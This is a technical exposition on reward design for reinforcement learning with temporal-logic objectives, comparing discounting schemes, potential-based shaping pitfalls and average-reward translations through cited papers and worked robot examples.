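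The goal is a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. An obvious approach is to give a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and use an ordinary discount factor. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows with a two-action example why this can fail. In a coffee-delivery version of the example, the robot can take a steady route and deliver on every second step forever, or it can risk a route through a room full of decorations. With probability α it gets through the room and can then deliver on every step. Otherwise it immediately breaks a decoration.

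The steady route is worth 1/(1 − γ²), counted from the first delivery, and the gamble is worth α/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, these are 5.26 and 8, so the robot gambles even though the steady route is certain to satisfy the formula. Voloshin and colleagues write that the gamble wins for every α above ½ at any discount factor. But their formula for these values gives a threshold of 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and falls toward ½ as γ approaches 1, so a more patient learner is slightly more inclined to gamble.

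In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) describe an office patrol with the same structure. A loose electrical wire blocks the short route between four rooms. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, with a 1/5 probability of being disabled. A discounted reward for each completed round can favour attempting the repair.

Potential-based shaping does not fix this. With the correct discount factor, it subtracts Φ(s₀) from both the 5.26 and the 8, so the robot still gambles. The telescoping argument shows only that shaping preserves the optimal policies of a reward, not that this reward has the same optimal policies as the formula.

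### Rewards that follow the probability of success

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) replace the objective that a run keep visiting accepting states forever with the objective that it reach a target state, which they add to the product of environment and automaton. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ, where ζ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the target.

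A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, however rarely they come. The steady route therefore scores 1 and the gamble α, for every ζ. The error comes from runs that make some accepting transitions and then fail. Let a be a policy's true probability of satisfying the formula, p its probability of reaching the target, and f its expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the set of states where it will stay for ever. Hahn and colleagues prove that

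a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

If the best policies have a true probability of satisfying the formula at least δ higher than all others, and (1 − ζ)f is below δ for every policy, then the optimal policy for the target is also optimal for the formula. It is enough to check policies that pick a fixed action in each product state, and there are finitely many of these.

When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ works in theory, but learning can still go wrong when ζ is low. A run with 20 accepting transitions before a dead end reaches the target with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. One chain is accepting throughout but ends in failure, and the other is accepting only at its end. At low ζ, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, and the resulting mixed policy succeeded half the time.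 At higher ζ, the learned policy chose the correct chain, but the estimated value of the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors instead of a target. In an accepting state the learner receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In any other state it receives nothing and discounts by γ. If n non-accepting steps separate consecutive visits, the value at a visit is

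(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ).

This is close to 1 if γ is much closer to 1 than γ_B is. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values in their experiments, the steady route (n = 1) is worth 0.999 and the gamble is worth α. With both factors at 0.99, the steady route would be worth 0.503. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, the value of every policy converges to its probability of satisfying the formula, and that for γ above some threshold, the policy with the highest value also maximizes that probability.

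In one gridworld, the robot accidentally moves sideways on 20% of its steps, and the shortest route to a safe cell has a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a different route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1.

The third scheme, from *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020), keeps the random jump to a target but gives the learner a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run jumps. In the 2018 version, an accepting transition has an expected reward of 1 − ζ, the chance of reaching the target. The new reward is 1/(1 − ζ) times that average, so it ranks policies identically, and it arrives much earlier. A discount can also replace the jump. The learner then receives ζⁱ for an accepting transition that follows i earlier accepting transitions,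 which Hahn and colleagues call a biased discount.

This reward replaces the base reward instead of adding to it, so it is not shaping in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell. Its guarantee is about satisfying the formula. The guarantee holds only for ζ above a threshold that depends on the environment, unless some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Shaping with a potential would be a separate step, applied to this reward.

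Voloshin and colleagues arrive at nearly the same scheme and call it eventual discounting. The learner receives a reward of 1 in each accepting state, discounts by γ there, and does not discount anywhere else. They bound the loss in success probability by 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failed runs. If that number is 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.20. The number can be infinite if there are infinitely many policies, since some may keep visiting accepting states for an arbitrarily long time before they fail.

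| Scheme | Reward | Discount at acceptance | Discount elsewhere | Steady route | Gamble, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discount, 0.9 | 1 per visit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 8 |
| Random target | 1 at the target | none, but the run may end | none | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.01 per visit | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Biased or eventual discount, 0.9 | 1 per visit | 0.9 | none | 10 | 8 |

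### A potential for a varying discount

Let γ(s) be the discount that the learner applies on leaving state s. After t steps, it multiplies rewards by the product of all discounts so far,

Γ_t = γ(s₀)γ(s₁)…γ(s_(t−1)), with Γ₀ = 1.

The matching shaping reward is

F = γ(s)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

At step t, its contribution to the return is Γ_t[γ(s_t)Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)]. Since Γ_t γ(s_t) = Γ_(t+1), this equals Γ_(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − Γ_tΦ(s_t). The sum over N steps telescopes to

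Γ_N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

With a constant discount, Γ_N is γ^N and the result reduces to the familiar one. If the discount depends on the transition, as in the biased scheme, the same derivation works with γ(s, s′) in place of γ(s). The learner must also receive F on the automaton's guesses, because each guess is a step in the product and changes the potential.

Under the two-discount scheme, every discount is below 1, so Γ_N shrinks to zero and shaping does not change which policies are optimal. Adding shaping is therefore safe whenever the two-discount reward is safe without it. Under eventual discounting, however, Γ_N shrinks only when the run visits accepting states.

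### Parking in a state with a high potential

Suppose a run visits accepting states k times and never again, and ends up staying in a state s with potential Φ(s). From then on, Γ_N remains at γ^k. Over the infinite run,

shaped return = base return + γ^k Φ(s) − Φ(s₀).

This end term never vanishes, although the run is infinite and the potential is bounded.

For example, let γ = 0.9, Φ(working) = 8 and Φ(broken) = 0. The robot is working, and its only route to the office succeeds with probability 0.6, after which it can deliver forever. Otherwise it breaks a decoration. In the base task, taking the route is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and standing still is worth 0. With shaping, taking the route is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Standing still earns 1 × 8 − 8 = 0 on every step, for a total of 0, so the robot stands still and is certain to violate the formula.

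Earlier deliveries do not affect this choice, because they scale both options by the same γ^k. In general, parking beats continuing when the potential of the parking place exceeds the best base value available from there, provided failed attempts end with potential 0. Here the robot parks if its chance of success is below 0.8.

Discounting by γ at each accepting visit is equivalent to ending the run there with probability 1 − γ, in a final state with potential 0. A run that keeps delivering eventually ends, but a parked run never does. The shaping fails here because undiscounted shaping, as described earlier, requires every policy to reach an end state with probability 1, and a policy that parks violates this condition.

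The same problem arises in Q-learning. Wiewiora's equivalence carries over to varying discounts, so a shaped learner that starts with all values at 0 behaves like an unshaped one that starts with a value of 8 in the working state. When the robot stands still, the unshaped update replaces 8 with 0 + 1 × 8, so the optimistic value never falls. Bozkurt and colleagues warn of this for undiscounted learning, where values that all start at 1 cannot decrease. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bellman equation can have several solutions when one of the two discount factors is 1.

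### Remedies

#### A small discount everywhere

If the learner also discounts slightly in non-accepting states, the end term vanishes. With a discount factor of 0.999, parking in the example earns a shaping reward of −0.001 × 8 = −0.008 per step, and the discounted rewards add up to −8 over an infinite run. Parking is then worth −8, its base value of 0 minus the potential of 8, so going is better again.

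This changes the base reward into the two-discount reward, so the preference for frequent visits partly returns. The table shows the effect for γ_B = 0.99 and a sure route with ten non-accepting steps between deliveries. If the gamble succeeds, it again allows a delivery on every step.

| Discount in non-accepting states | Value of the sure route | Gamble wins if α exceeds | Steps for a parked end term to halve |
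|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 6,931 |
| 0.99999 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 69,315 |

A discount factor close enough to 1 to rank these routes well shrinks the end term very slowly. At 0.99999, 99% of a parked robot's end term remains after 1,000 steps, the length of the longer episodes in the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues. If training stops there without bootstrapping and keeps the final potential, parking still looks better than going. If the learner bootstraps, the optimistic value falls, but halving it takes about 69,000 updates even with a learning rate of 1.

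Setting the potential to 0 at the time limit makes the shaping correct for the truncated task, but that task is itself biased. In 100 steps with eventual discounting at γ = 0.99, the steady route gives 50 visits and a return of 39.5, while a successful gamble gives 100 visits and a return of 63.4. The gamble has the higher expected return if α exceeds 0.62.

#### Zero potential on failed runs

Setting the potential to zero in the broken state removes the end term from runs that can no longer succeed, and the designer can identify such states from the automaton. This does not affect a parked robot, which could still deliver but never does.

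To remove every end term this way, the potential must be 0 wherever the robot can stay forever without an accepting visit. If the robot can stand still in every state, only the delivered state can have a nonzero potential. It is also harmless to give all these places, including the broken state, the same potential c, if c is below 1/(1 − γ). Apart from −Φ(s₀), the shaped return is then c plus (1 − (1 − γ)c) times the base return, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. Either way, the potential no longer guides the robot from one non-accepting state to the next.

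Xuan and colleagues prove a related result for the Bellman equation, whose solution is unique and correct if values are 0 in every rejecting component. A rejecting component is a set of non-accepting states that a run under the given policy never leaves. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) shows that this condition holds throughout its dynamic-programming updates. In the shaped task, the corresponding value is −Φ(s) instead of 0. A learner can assign −Φ(s) to the broken state in advance, but whether a working state belongs to a rejecting component depends on the policy.

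The designer can avoid this difficulty with a potential that fades, such as 0.99ʲ Φ(s), where j is the number of steps since the last accepting visit. A parked robot's end term then goes to 0, while the base reward is unchanged. The sum telescopes because the faded potential is a fixed function of s and j. The learner's state must include j, or the one-step updates will be wrong, as they are when the automaton state is hidden.

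#### A potential that is small next to the reward

Under eventual discounting, certain success is worth 1/(1 − γ), which grows as γ approaches 1. A fixed potential does not grow, so its end term matters less and less. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest potentials, counting 0 as one of them. Shaping can then change the difference between two policies by at most R, so the policy that is best with shaping falls short of the best base return by at most R. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns returns into approximate probabilities, and the bound of Hahn and colleagues from above gives a condition for the formula:

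(1 − γ)(f + R) < δ.

If this holds for every policy's f, then among policies with a fixed action in each product state, any that is optimal with shaping is also optimal for the formula. In the parking example, (1 − γ)R is 0.8, and the robot parks if its chance of success is below that value. With Φ still at 8 and γ raised to 0.99, it parks only if its chance is below 0.08. Policy invariance for the reward still fails here, but the shaped reward leads to the right policy for the formula.

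### Shaping from a limit-deterministic automaton

*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) applies shaping to eventual discounting. Its method, DRL², treats the automaton as a small random process by assigning a probability to each transition between automaton states. It then computes the expected eventually discounted reward from each automaton state and uses these values as the potential.

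The method initially treats all transitions that the automaton allows from a state as equally likely. In the coffee automaton, working and delivered each lead to each of the three states with probability 1/3. At γ = 0.99, the values satisfy V(working) = [V(working) + V(delivered)]/3 and V(delivered) = 1 + 0.99[V(working) + V(delivered)]/3. The solution is 0.99 for working, 1.98 for delivered and 0 for broken. Reaching the delivered state therefore raises the potential before the robot has learned anything about the environment. During training, the method combines these initial probabilities with counts of the agent's transitions.

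Bagatella and colleagues guarantee that a policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it if Γ_t goes to zero under that policy. They note in a footnote that this happens only if the policy visits accepting states infinitely often, and so satisfies the formula. But every such run already has the maximum base return, 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that meets the condition with probability 1 is optimal in the base task regardless of the shaping. The proposition doesn't cover whether shaping leads the learner to such a policy, or what happens if the best chance of success is below 1. They acknowledge that the condition can fail in stochastic environments whose automaton has a state like "broken".

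A stronger statement is available for their potentials if they stay fixed. No value in the random process can exceed 1/(1 − γ). With F as derived above, a run that stops after k accepting visits has a shaped return of

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^k Φ(s) − Φ(s₀),

which is below the 1/(1 − γ) − Φ(s₀) of a successful run whenever Φ(s) is below 1/(1 − γ). If certain success is possible, every policy that is optimal with shaping therefore succeeds with certainty.

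If certain success is impossible, the robot can still do better by parking, though the initial potentials make this unlikely. With Φ(working) at 0.99 and success worth 100, it parks only if its chance of success is below about 1%. Experience can raise Φ(working) to about 16 if, in the counts, 95% of working periods end in a delivery and 5% in a broken decoration, and the robot always returns to working after a delivery. In an unusually dangerous part of the building, the robot then prefers to park if its chance of lasting success is below 16%. The potential therefore also changes during training, and Bagatella and colleagues note that a changing reward may cause trouble in very stochastic environments.

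The printed shaping reward, γ(s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), has a separate problem. It uses the discount of the state the agent enters, while the printed objective uses the discount of the state the agent leaves. If the two discounts differ, an extra reward of [γ(s′) − γ(s)]Φ(s′) remains, much as with the mismatched constant factors in the previous section.

This can make the gamble preferable again. Let γ = 0.9, with potentials of 10 for delivered, 5 for working and 0 for broken. With the correct F, the steady route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the gamble with α = 0.8 is worth 8 − 5 = 3. The printed F adds an extra −0.1 × 10 on each entry into the delivered state and +0.1 × 5 on each departure from it to working. The steady route repeats both forever, so its value drops to 0, while the gamble's drops only to 2.2. The printed formula is correct for a learner that applies the discount on arrival, so anyone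 implementing the method should check that the learner and the shaping follow the same convention.

Automata without a state like *broken* need an extra step. If an accepting state is reachable from everywhere and every transition is possible, all values equal 1/(1 − γ). With the correct F, the shaping reward on leaving an accepting state is then −1, which cancels the base reward, so every run has the same shaped return. Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary failure state that seems reachable from everywhere. Since the agent never enters it, the estimated probability of entering it shrinks during training. Without it, their method did no better than learning without shaping.

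The experiments tested DRL² with Q-learning in gridworlds where the agent had to reach a zone without leaving a narrow corridor, visit zones in order, or cycle through them forever. The alternatives were no exploration bonus, a potential based on visit counts, and the experience replay of Voloshin and colleagues, which relabels past transitions with other automaton states. DRL² learned more efficiently than all three, most clearly on the longer tasks. This advantage largely held when the environment repeated the previous action on 10% of steps. When the zones were closer together, the replay method learned about as efficiently as DRL².

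A potential computed by value iteration, which is closer to Toro Icarte and colleagues' construction, did well on some tasks and worse on others. Bagatella and colleagues explain that under eventual discounting, the optimal values of all non-failure states are nearly equal, so they give the agent little guidance. Results were noisier with a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and a running robot, but DRL² was competitive on the easier tasks and appeared to have an advantage on the harder ones.

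These experiments measure the eventually discounted base return, so a learner cannot score well by collecting shaping reward. They do not test the parking problem because, according to Bagatella and colleagues, the optimal policies in their tasks meet the condition on Γ_t. Testing it would require a task where even the best policy sometimes fails and the agent can wait safely in a state with a high potential.

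## Average reward: what state potentials preserve and what they change

The discount schemes for infinite runs work only if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. In a task that never ends, the learner can avoid this problem by maximising average reward per step instead of discounted reward.

### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step,

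g = lim (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(n−1)] as n grows.

The bias is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of the gain from a given start,

b(s) = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …].

(If a run repeats a fixed cycle, the partial sums keep oscillating, and b(s) is their average.)

For example, a robot earns 0.5 on every step once it reaches its post and nothing on the way. A short route takes 4 steps and a long one takes 10. Both have gain 0.5, but their biases are −2 and −5. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain how these numbers relate to discounted values. For γ near 1, the discounted value is approximately

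g/(1 − γ) + b(s).

At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 48.03, and the approximation gives 50 − 2 = 48.

Some tasks have a natural discount. If an outside event shuts the robot down with probability 1 − γ on each step, its expected total reward equals the discounted return. Without such an event, the discount is only a convenience, and it gives early rewards more weight. The gain depends only on the infinitely long tail of the run, as Dai (2023) notes in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*. A robot that can earn 0.5 per step from now on, or nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step forever, should wait if it runs indefinitely. A discounted learner waits only if γ²⁰ exceeds 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.966.

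### Why every policy keeps its gain

With no discount in the objective, the shaping reward has none either:

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). If the largest and smallest potentials differ by R, shaping changes the average reward over those n steps by at most R/n, which tends to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore leaves every policy's gain unchanged, so the policies with the highest gain stay the same. Dai and Walter (2019) give this proof in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*.

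The argument works without an end state and with any finite potential at the accepting state. The parking problem from eventual discounting also disappears, because a robot that moves to a state of potential 8 and stays there collects the 8 only once, which adds 8/n to its average over n steps.

However, the potential must be bounded. If the product state includes a count of all deliveries so far and Φ equals that count, then F adds 1 to the reward for every delivery, forever. An automaton with finitely many states can't produce such a potential.

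The one-step updates are also safe. Average-reward versions of Q-learning look for values that satisfy

q(s, a) = E[r − g + max q(s′, a′)].

As in the discounted case, q − Φ satisfies the same equation for the shaped reward, so the ranking of actions in each state does not change. (Potentials that also depend on the action, which Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) use in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, can change this ranking and need a separate theorem.)

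Shaping can still make the task easier to learn. In an example from Dai and Walter, an agent earns 0.89 per step in one state and 0.90 in another. Trying to switch states gives the same reward as staying and succeeds 5% of the time, so immediate rewards do not help the agent choose an action. Giving the better state a potential of 0.1 raises the expected reward for trying to enter it from 0.89 to 0.895 and lowers the expected reward for trying to leave it from 0.90 to 0.895. The better action now has the higher expected immediate reward in both states.

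They measure a task's difficulty by the most reward an agent must expect to give up, relative to the maximum reward per step, when travelling between two states. In this example, shaping lowers this from 2.2 to 2.1. They prove that in a large class of tasks, shaping can at most halve or double it.

### A discount left in the shaping reward

A designer who copies F from discounted code gets

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

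The bracket does not affect the gain. The last term is the standing reward from mismatched discount factors, here for a learner whose own discount factor is 1. Write Φ̄ for the policy's long-run mean potential. The gain then changes by

(γ − 1)Φ̄.

With γ = 0.99, shaping lowers the gain of a loop with mean potential 20 from 1.0 to 1.0 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8. A loop with gain 0.9 and potential 0 keeps its gain, so the learner chooses it even though its original gain is lower.

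In an automaton task, Φ̄ is the average of the automaton states' potentials, weighted by the share of time the robot spends in each. Adding the same constant to every potential lowers all gains equally, so in a task without end it doesn't change which policy is best. If the potentials differ by at most R, the policy that is best with this shaping falls short of the best gain by at most (1 − γ)R.

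A well-informed potential does not prevent the error. Suppose Φ is the optimal discounted value of each state, a choice that works well in discounted tasks. The expected shaped reward for an action is then zero if the action is optimal for the discounted task, and negative otherwise. A learner that maximises the average of these rewards therefore learns behaviour that is optimal for the discounted task, even though the average-reward formulation was meant to avoid discounting.

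For example, a robot at its base can stay for a step and get a reward of 0.9, or make a 20-step round and get a reward of 20 at the end. The round has the higher gain, 1.0 against 0.9. With γ = 0.95, however, staying has a discounted value of 18, while repeating the round has a discounted value of only 11.8. With the discounted values as potentials and γ in F, staying has a shaped gain of 0. The shaped reward is −4 for the first step of the round and 0 for the other 19, so the round's shaped gain is −0.2.

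A learner that uses a discount γ near 1 as a substitute for average reward should use the same γ in F. Its average shaped reward will still differ from its average base reward by (γ − 1)Φ̄, so the learner should be evaluated on the average base reward.

### Ties that the bias would break

Even with the correct F, shaping changes the bias. Over n steps from s, it adds Φ(s_n) − Φ(s) to the total reward, and in the long run the expected value of Φ(s_n) averages Φ̄. The shaped bias is therefore

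b′(s) = b(s) + Φ̄ − Φ(s).

The term Φ(s) is the same for all policies, but Φ̄ depends on the loop a policy ends up in. So two policies keep their order if they end up in the same loop, but their order can flip if they end up in different loops of equal gain.

Suppose a robot fills coffee orders, and each order takes one step to pick up the coffee and one to deliver it. Some customers pay 2 at pickup and others pay 2 on delivery. The robot serves only one kind of customer. The automaton has potential 4 while the robot is carrying an unpaid coffee and 0 otherwise.

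| Loop | Base rewards | Gain | Base bias | Mean potential | Shaped rewards | Shaped bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid at pickup | 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| paid on delivery | 0, 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 4, −2 | 1.5 |

The gain is 1 throughout, but shaping changes the bias. Without shaping, the bias is higher when the robot serves customers who pay early. Shaping gives the robot a reward of 4 when it picks up an unpaid coffee and subtracts 4 on delivery, so the reward in this loop now appears to come earlier.

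The two loops have equal q-values at the start both before and after shaping, so an average-reward Q-learner is indifferent between them. The change in bias matters for methods that use the bias to break ties. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, describe an algorithm that first maximises the gain and then the bias among policies with the highest gain. They motivate it with a two-state environment in which every policy has gain −1, and a discounted learner picks the better action only if γ is above 10/11. With such an algorithm, a designer can use the shaped reward in the first stage and the base reward in the second.

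Discounted learners do not have this problem if F uses their γ. The discount in F lowers the gain by (1 − γ)Φ̄, which distorts the gain in an average-reward task. In the discounted approximation g/(1 − γ) + b(s), however, this change contributes −Φ̄, which cancels the +Φ̄ in the bias and leaves only −Φ(s). Shaping therefore does not affect a discounted learner's choice between equal loops.

### An automaton that resets without paying

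Many automata describe a single delivery. To make a continuing task out of one, a programmer can return the automaton to its initial state after each acceptance. If the code does this between steps, after computing F, no shaping reward covers the jump. The potentials then no longer cancel over a full cycle, and each cycle leaks

Φ(accepting) − Φ(initial).

Suppose the leak is 5 and the robot chooses between two 10-step cycles. One is a delivery worth 1, which ends in acceptance and a reset, and the other is an errand worth 3, which leaves the automaton in its initial state. Their base gains are 0.1 and 0.3. With shaping, the delivery cycle has a gain of (1 + 5)/10 = 0.6 and the errand's gain is still 0.3, so the robot makes deliveries.

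If every cycle has the same leak, short cycles benefit most. A 5-step delivery worth 1 has gain 0.2, and a 10-step delivery worth 3 has gain 0.3. With a leak of 5 per cycle, the gains become 1.2 and 0.8. If every delivery is worth 1 and nothing else earns a reward, the leak is harmless because it multiplies all gains by the same positive factor. Simple test tasks will therefore not reveal the mistake, as with nonzero terminal potentials.

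Carrying over the rule of zero potential at terminal states from episodic code can create a leak. With the earlier potentials of 2 for u0 and 3 for u1, setting the accepting state's potential to 0 makes each cycle leak 0 − 2 = −2. A delivery worth 1 then gives the robot a total reward of −1, so its best policy is never to deliver. The zero was correct in the episodic task because nothing followed the accepting state, but here the next cycle starts at potential 2, and the robot never receives the 2 for getting back there.

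Treating the reset as part of the run fixes the problem. If the reset happens within the delivery step, F on that step should use the potential of the initial state as Φ(s′). If the reset is a separate step, F on that step should be Φ(initial) − Φ(accepting). A designer can check for leftover shaping reward by summing F over any cycle that returns to the same product state, since the sum must be zero.

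### States that a run never leaves

The gain does not depend on anything that happens before the robot settles into its final loop. In the original coffee task, with absorbing terminal states that give no reward, a delivery, a broken decoration and endless wandering all have gain 0. The bias equals the total reward, so it distinguishes a delivery from the other two outcomes, but it is 1 whether the delivery happens on step 4 or step 400. If the accepting state instead gives a reward of 1 on every step, the gain equals the probability of reaching it. The delivery on step 400 then has the same gain as the one on step 4, but its bias is lower by 396.

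With a violating state, policies can differ even more and still have the same gain. For example, two robots may both deliver on every second step, one with a 0.1% risk per step of breaking a decoration and the other with a 10% risk. If the broken state is absorbing and gives no reward, both have gain 0, even though the first makes about 500 deliveries before it fails and the second about 5.

When runs end in absorbing states, Φ̄ is the expected potential of the final state. The bias shift Φ̄ − Φ(s) therefore combines the end term that Grześ analysed, at γ = 1, with the usual −Φ(s₀). Policies keep their order by bias if all the absorbing states have the same potential and every policy reaches one.

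A robot that maximizes average reward also takes the gamble from the section on infinite runs. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the steady route has gain 0.5. The risky route succeeds with probability 0.8 and then delivers on every step, so its gain is 0.8, the weighted average of a rate of 1 after success and 0 after failure.

A robot that learns in one unbroken run also cannot gather more experience from other automaton states once its automaton enters an absorbing state. Convergence proofs for average-reward Q-learning usually assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. The product of the environment and the automaton often breaks this assumption even when the environment alone meets it.

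### A translation for one unbroken run

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, keep the product communicating by letting the learner reset the automaton. They start from a Büchi automaton and give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for every other one. They add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state, leaves the environment unchanged and incurs a fixed penalty c. From any product state, the robot can now walk back to where it started, reset the automaton and reach any product state it could reach at the start.

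The reset erases the automaton's memory of what happened before, so the method covers only formulas for which the past does not matter in one particular sense. If an infinite run satisfies the formula, it must still satisfy it after any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the front. Such formulas are called absolute liveness specifications. They include ◇m ("at some point a delivery") and □◇m ("always another delivery to come"), but not □¬d ("never a broken decoration"), which a single bad step at the start can violate. A designer can weaken the coffee formula to

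◇□¬d ∧ □◇m,

which allows any finite number of broken decorations as long as they eventually stop. For many robots that is a serious concession, but a learner that never restarts is likely to break something while it learns.

In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1. The gamble therefore doesn't arise, because a robot that fails can always try again.

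The penalty keeps the robot from resetting forever. If every policy that keeps resetting does so at least once in 200 steps on average, any penalty c below −200 outweighs the most such a policy could earn between resets. The best policy then resets only finitely often. If its gain is positive, its final loop includes accepting transitions, so the run satisfies the formula regardless of what came before. The required penalty depends on the unknown environment, although in theory a larger penalty is always safe.

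The guarantee applies to policies with a fixed action in each product state. For ◇□a ("from some point on, always a"), a policy with unlimited memory could stay in a for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. Its average reward would be as good as if it stayed in a forever, but its automaton never stops resetting.

As a shortcut, Kazemi and colleagues' code resets the automaton as soon as it enters a state from which it can never accept, and gives a reward of c. They call this reward shaping because the optimal policies stay the same, but it does not use a potential. If a designer adds potential-based shaping as well, the resets need their own shaping term F. Otherwise, the agent keeps the shaping reward it collected before each reset. Suppose c = −1, their default, and the potential rises by 5 over ten steps before an unshaped reset. Each 11-step cycle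 then yields a net reward of 4, or 0.36 per step. This is more than the robot would get from a loop with one accepting transition every ten steps, so it keeps resetting and never satisfies the formula.

#### Experiments without restarts

They tested the method with differential Q-learning, which learns an estimate of the gain alongside its Q-values and subtracts it from each reward. For comparison, they ran ordinary Q-learning with two translations described earlier, the random target of Hahn and colleagues and the two discounts of Bozkurt and colleagues. For each task, they trained each method with 200 random combinations of settings, running each combination once for 10 million steps with no restarts. Neither older method found a successful policy with any combination on many of the tasks. On every task, at least some combinations for the new method produced a policy that satisfied the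 formula with probability 1.

In a second test, the older methods could restart from the initial state, while the new method still trained without restarts. The researchers tuned all the methods by hand. The table gives training times in seconds for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Random target, restarts | Two discounts, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
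| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten tasks, the new method was fastest on three and slowest on three, including the two largest. The first test is good evidence that the older translations need restarts. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from average reward, because the new method also adds the automaton reset. Testing a discounted learner with the same reset action would separate the two effects.

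#### Adding a second reward

The same paper lets a designer maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. These goals can conflict. In a two-state example, the formula requires the robot to visit state a again and again, but only staying in the other state gives reward. A policy that repeatedly stays there for k rewarded steps and then visits a has a gain of k/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it. With k = 18, the gain is 0.9.

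Their reward machine has an extra bit that switches on with a small probability β at each step and stays on until the robot makes an accepting transition. While the bit is on, the robot's reward is lower than any ordinary reward. The robot collects the ordinary reward most of the time, but occasionally has to make progress on the formula to get back to it. For small enough β and a large enough reset penalty, the best policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen margin of the best gain. In seven test tasks, the learned policies all satisfied their formulas with probability 1. In the two-state example, the average reward was 0.999.

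### A translation for every ω-regular objective

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, cover the formulas that the reset excludes. They first prove that a reward on environment transitions alone cannot work, so the reward has to depend on memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it drives the same loop for the rest of its run as a car that never visits the station, so both have the same gain under any reward on environment transitions alone.

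Their reward machine rewards commitment to a successful loop. It is built from groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula, with one action fixed for each state. The robot receives a reward of 1 on every step in which it is in such a group and has not departed from the fixed actions. Without the fixed actions, the robot could also be rewarded for following a loop in the group that never reaches an accepting state. The gain depends on whether the robot succeeds, not on how often it delivers. The steady route can have a gain of 1, and the gamble at most 0.8.

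If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. It enters this state after a departure from the fixed actions and gives a reward of 0 from then on. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to store every product transition that has occurred, compute the groups from those, and revise them when a new transition occurs. A new transition also restores the reward after an earlier departure, since the fixed actions may have been based on an incomplete set of transitions.

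This memory has exponentially many possible states. With two environment states, three automaton states and two actions, there are 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 possible transitions and 2⁷² sets of them. A single run passes through at most 73 of these sets, because the memory only grows.

For every policy, the gain under this machine is at most the probability of satisfying the formula, and the best gain equals the best probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best gain is therefore also within 0.01 of the best probability. This guarantee does not require a parameter such as ζ or c to exceed an unknown threshold.

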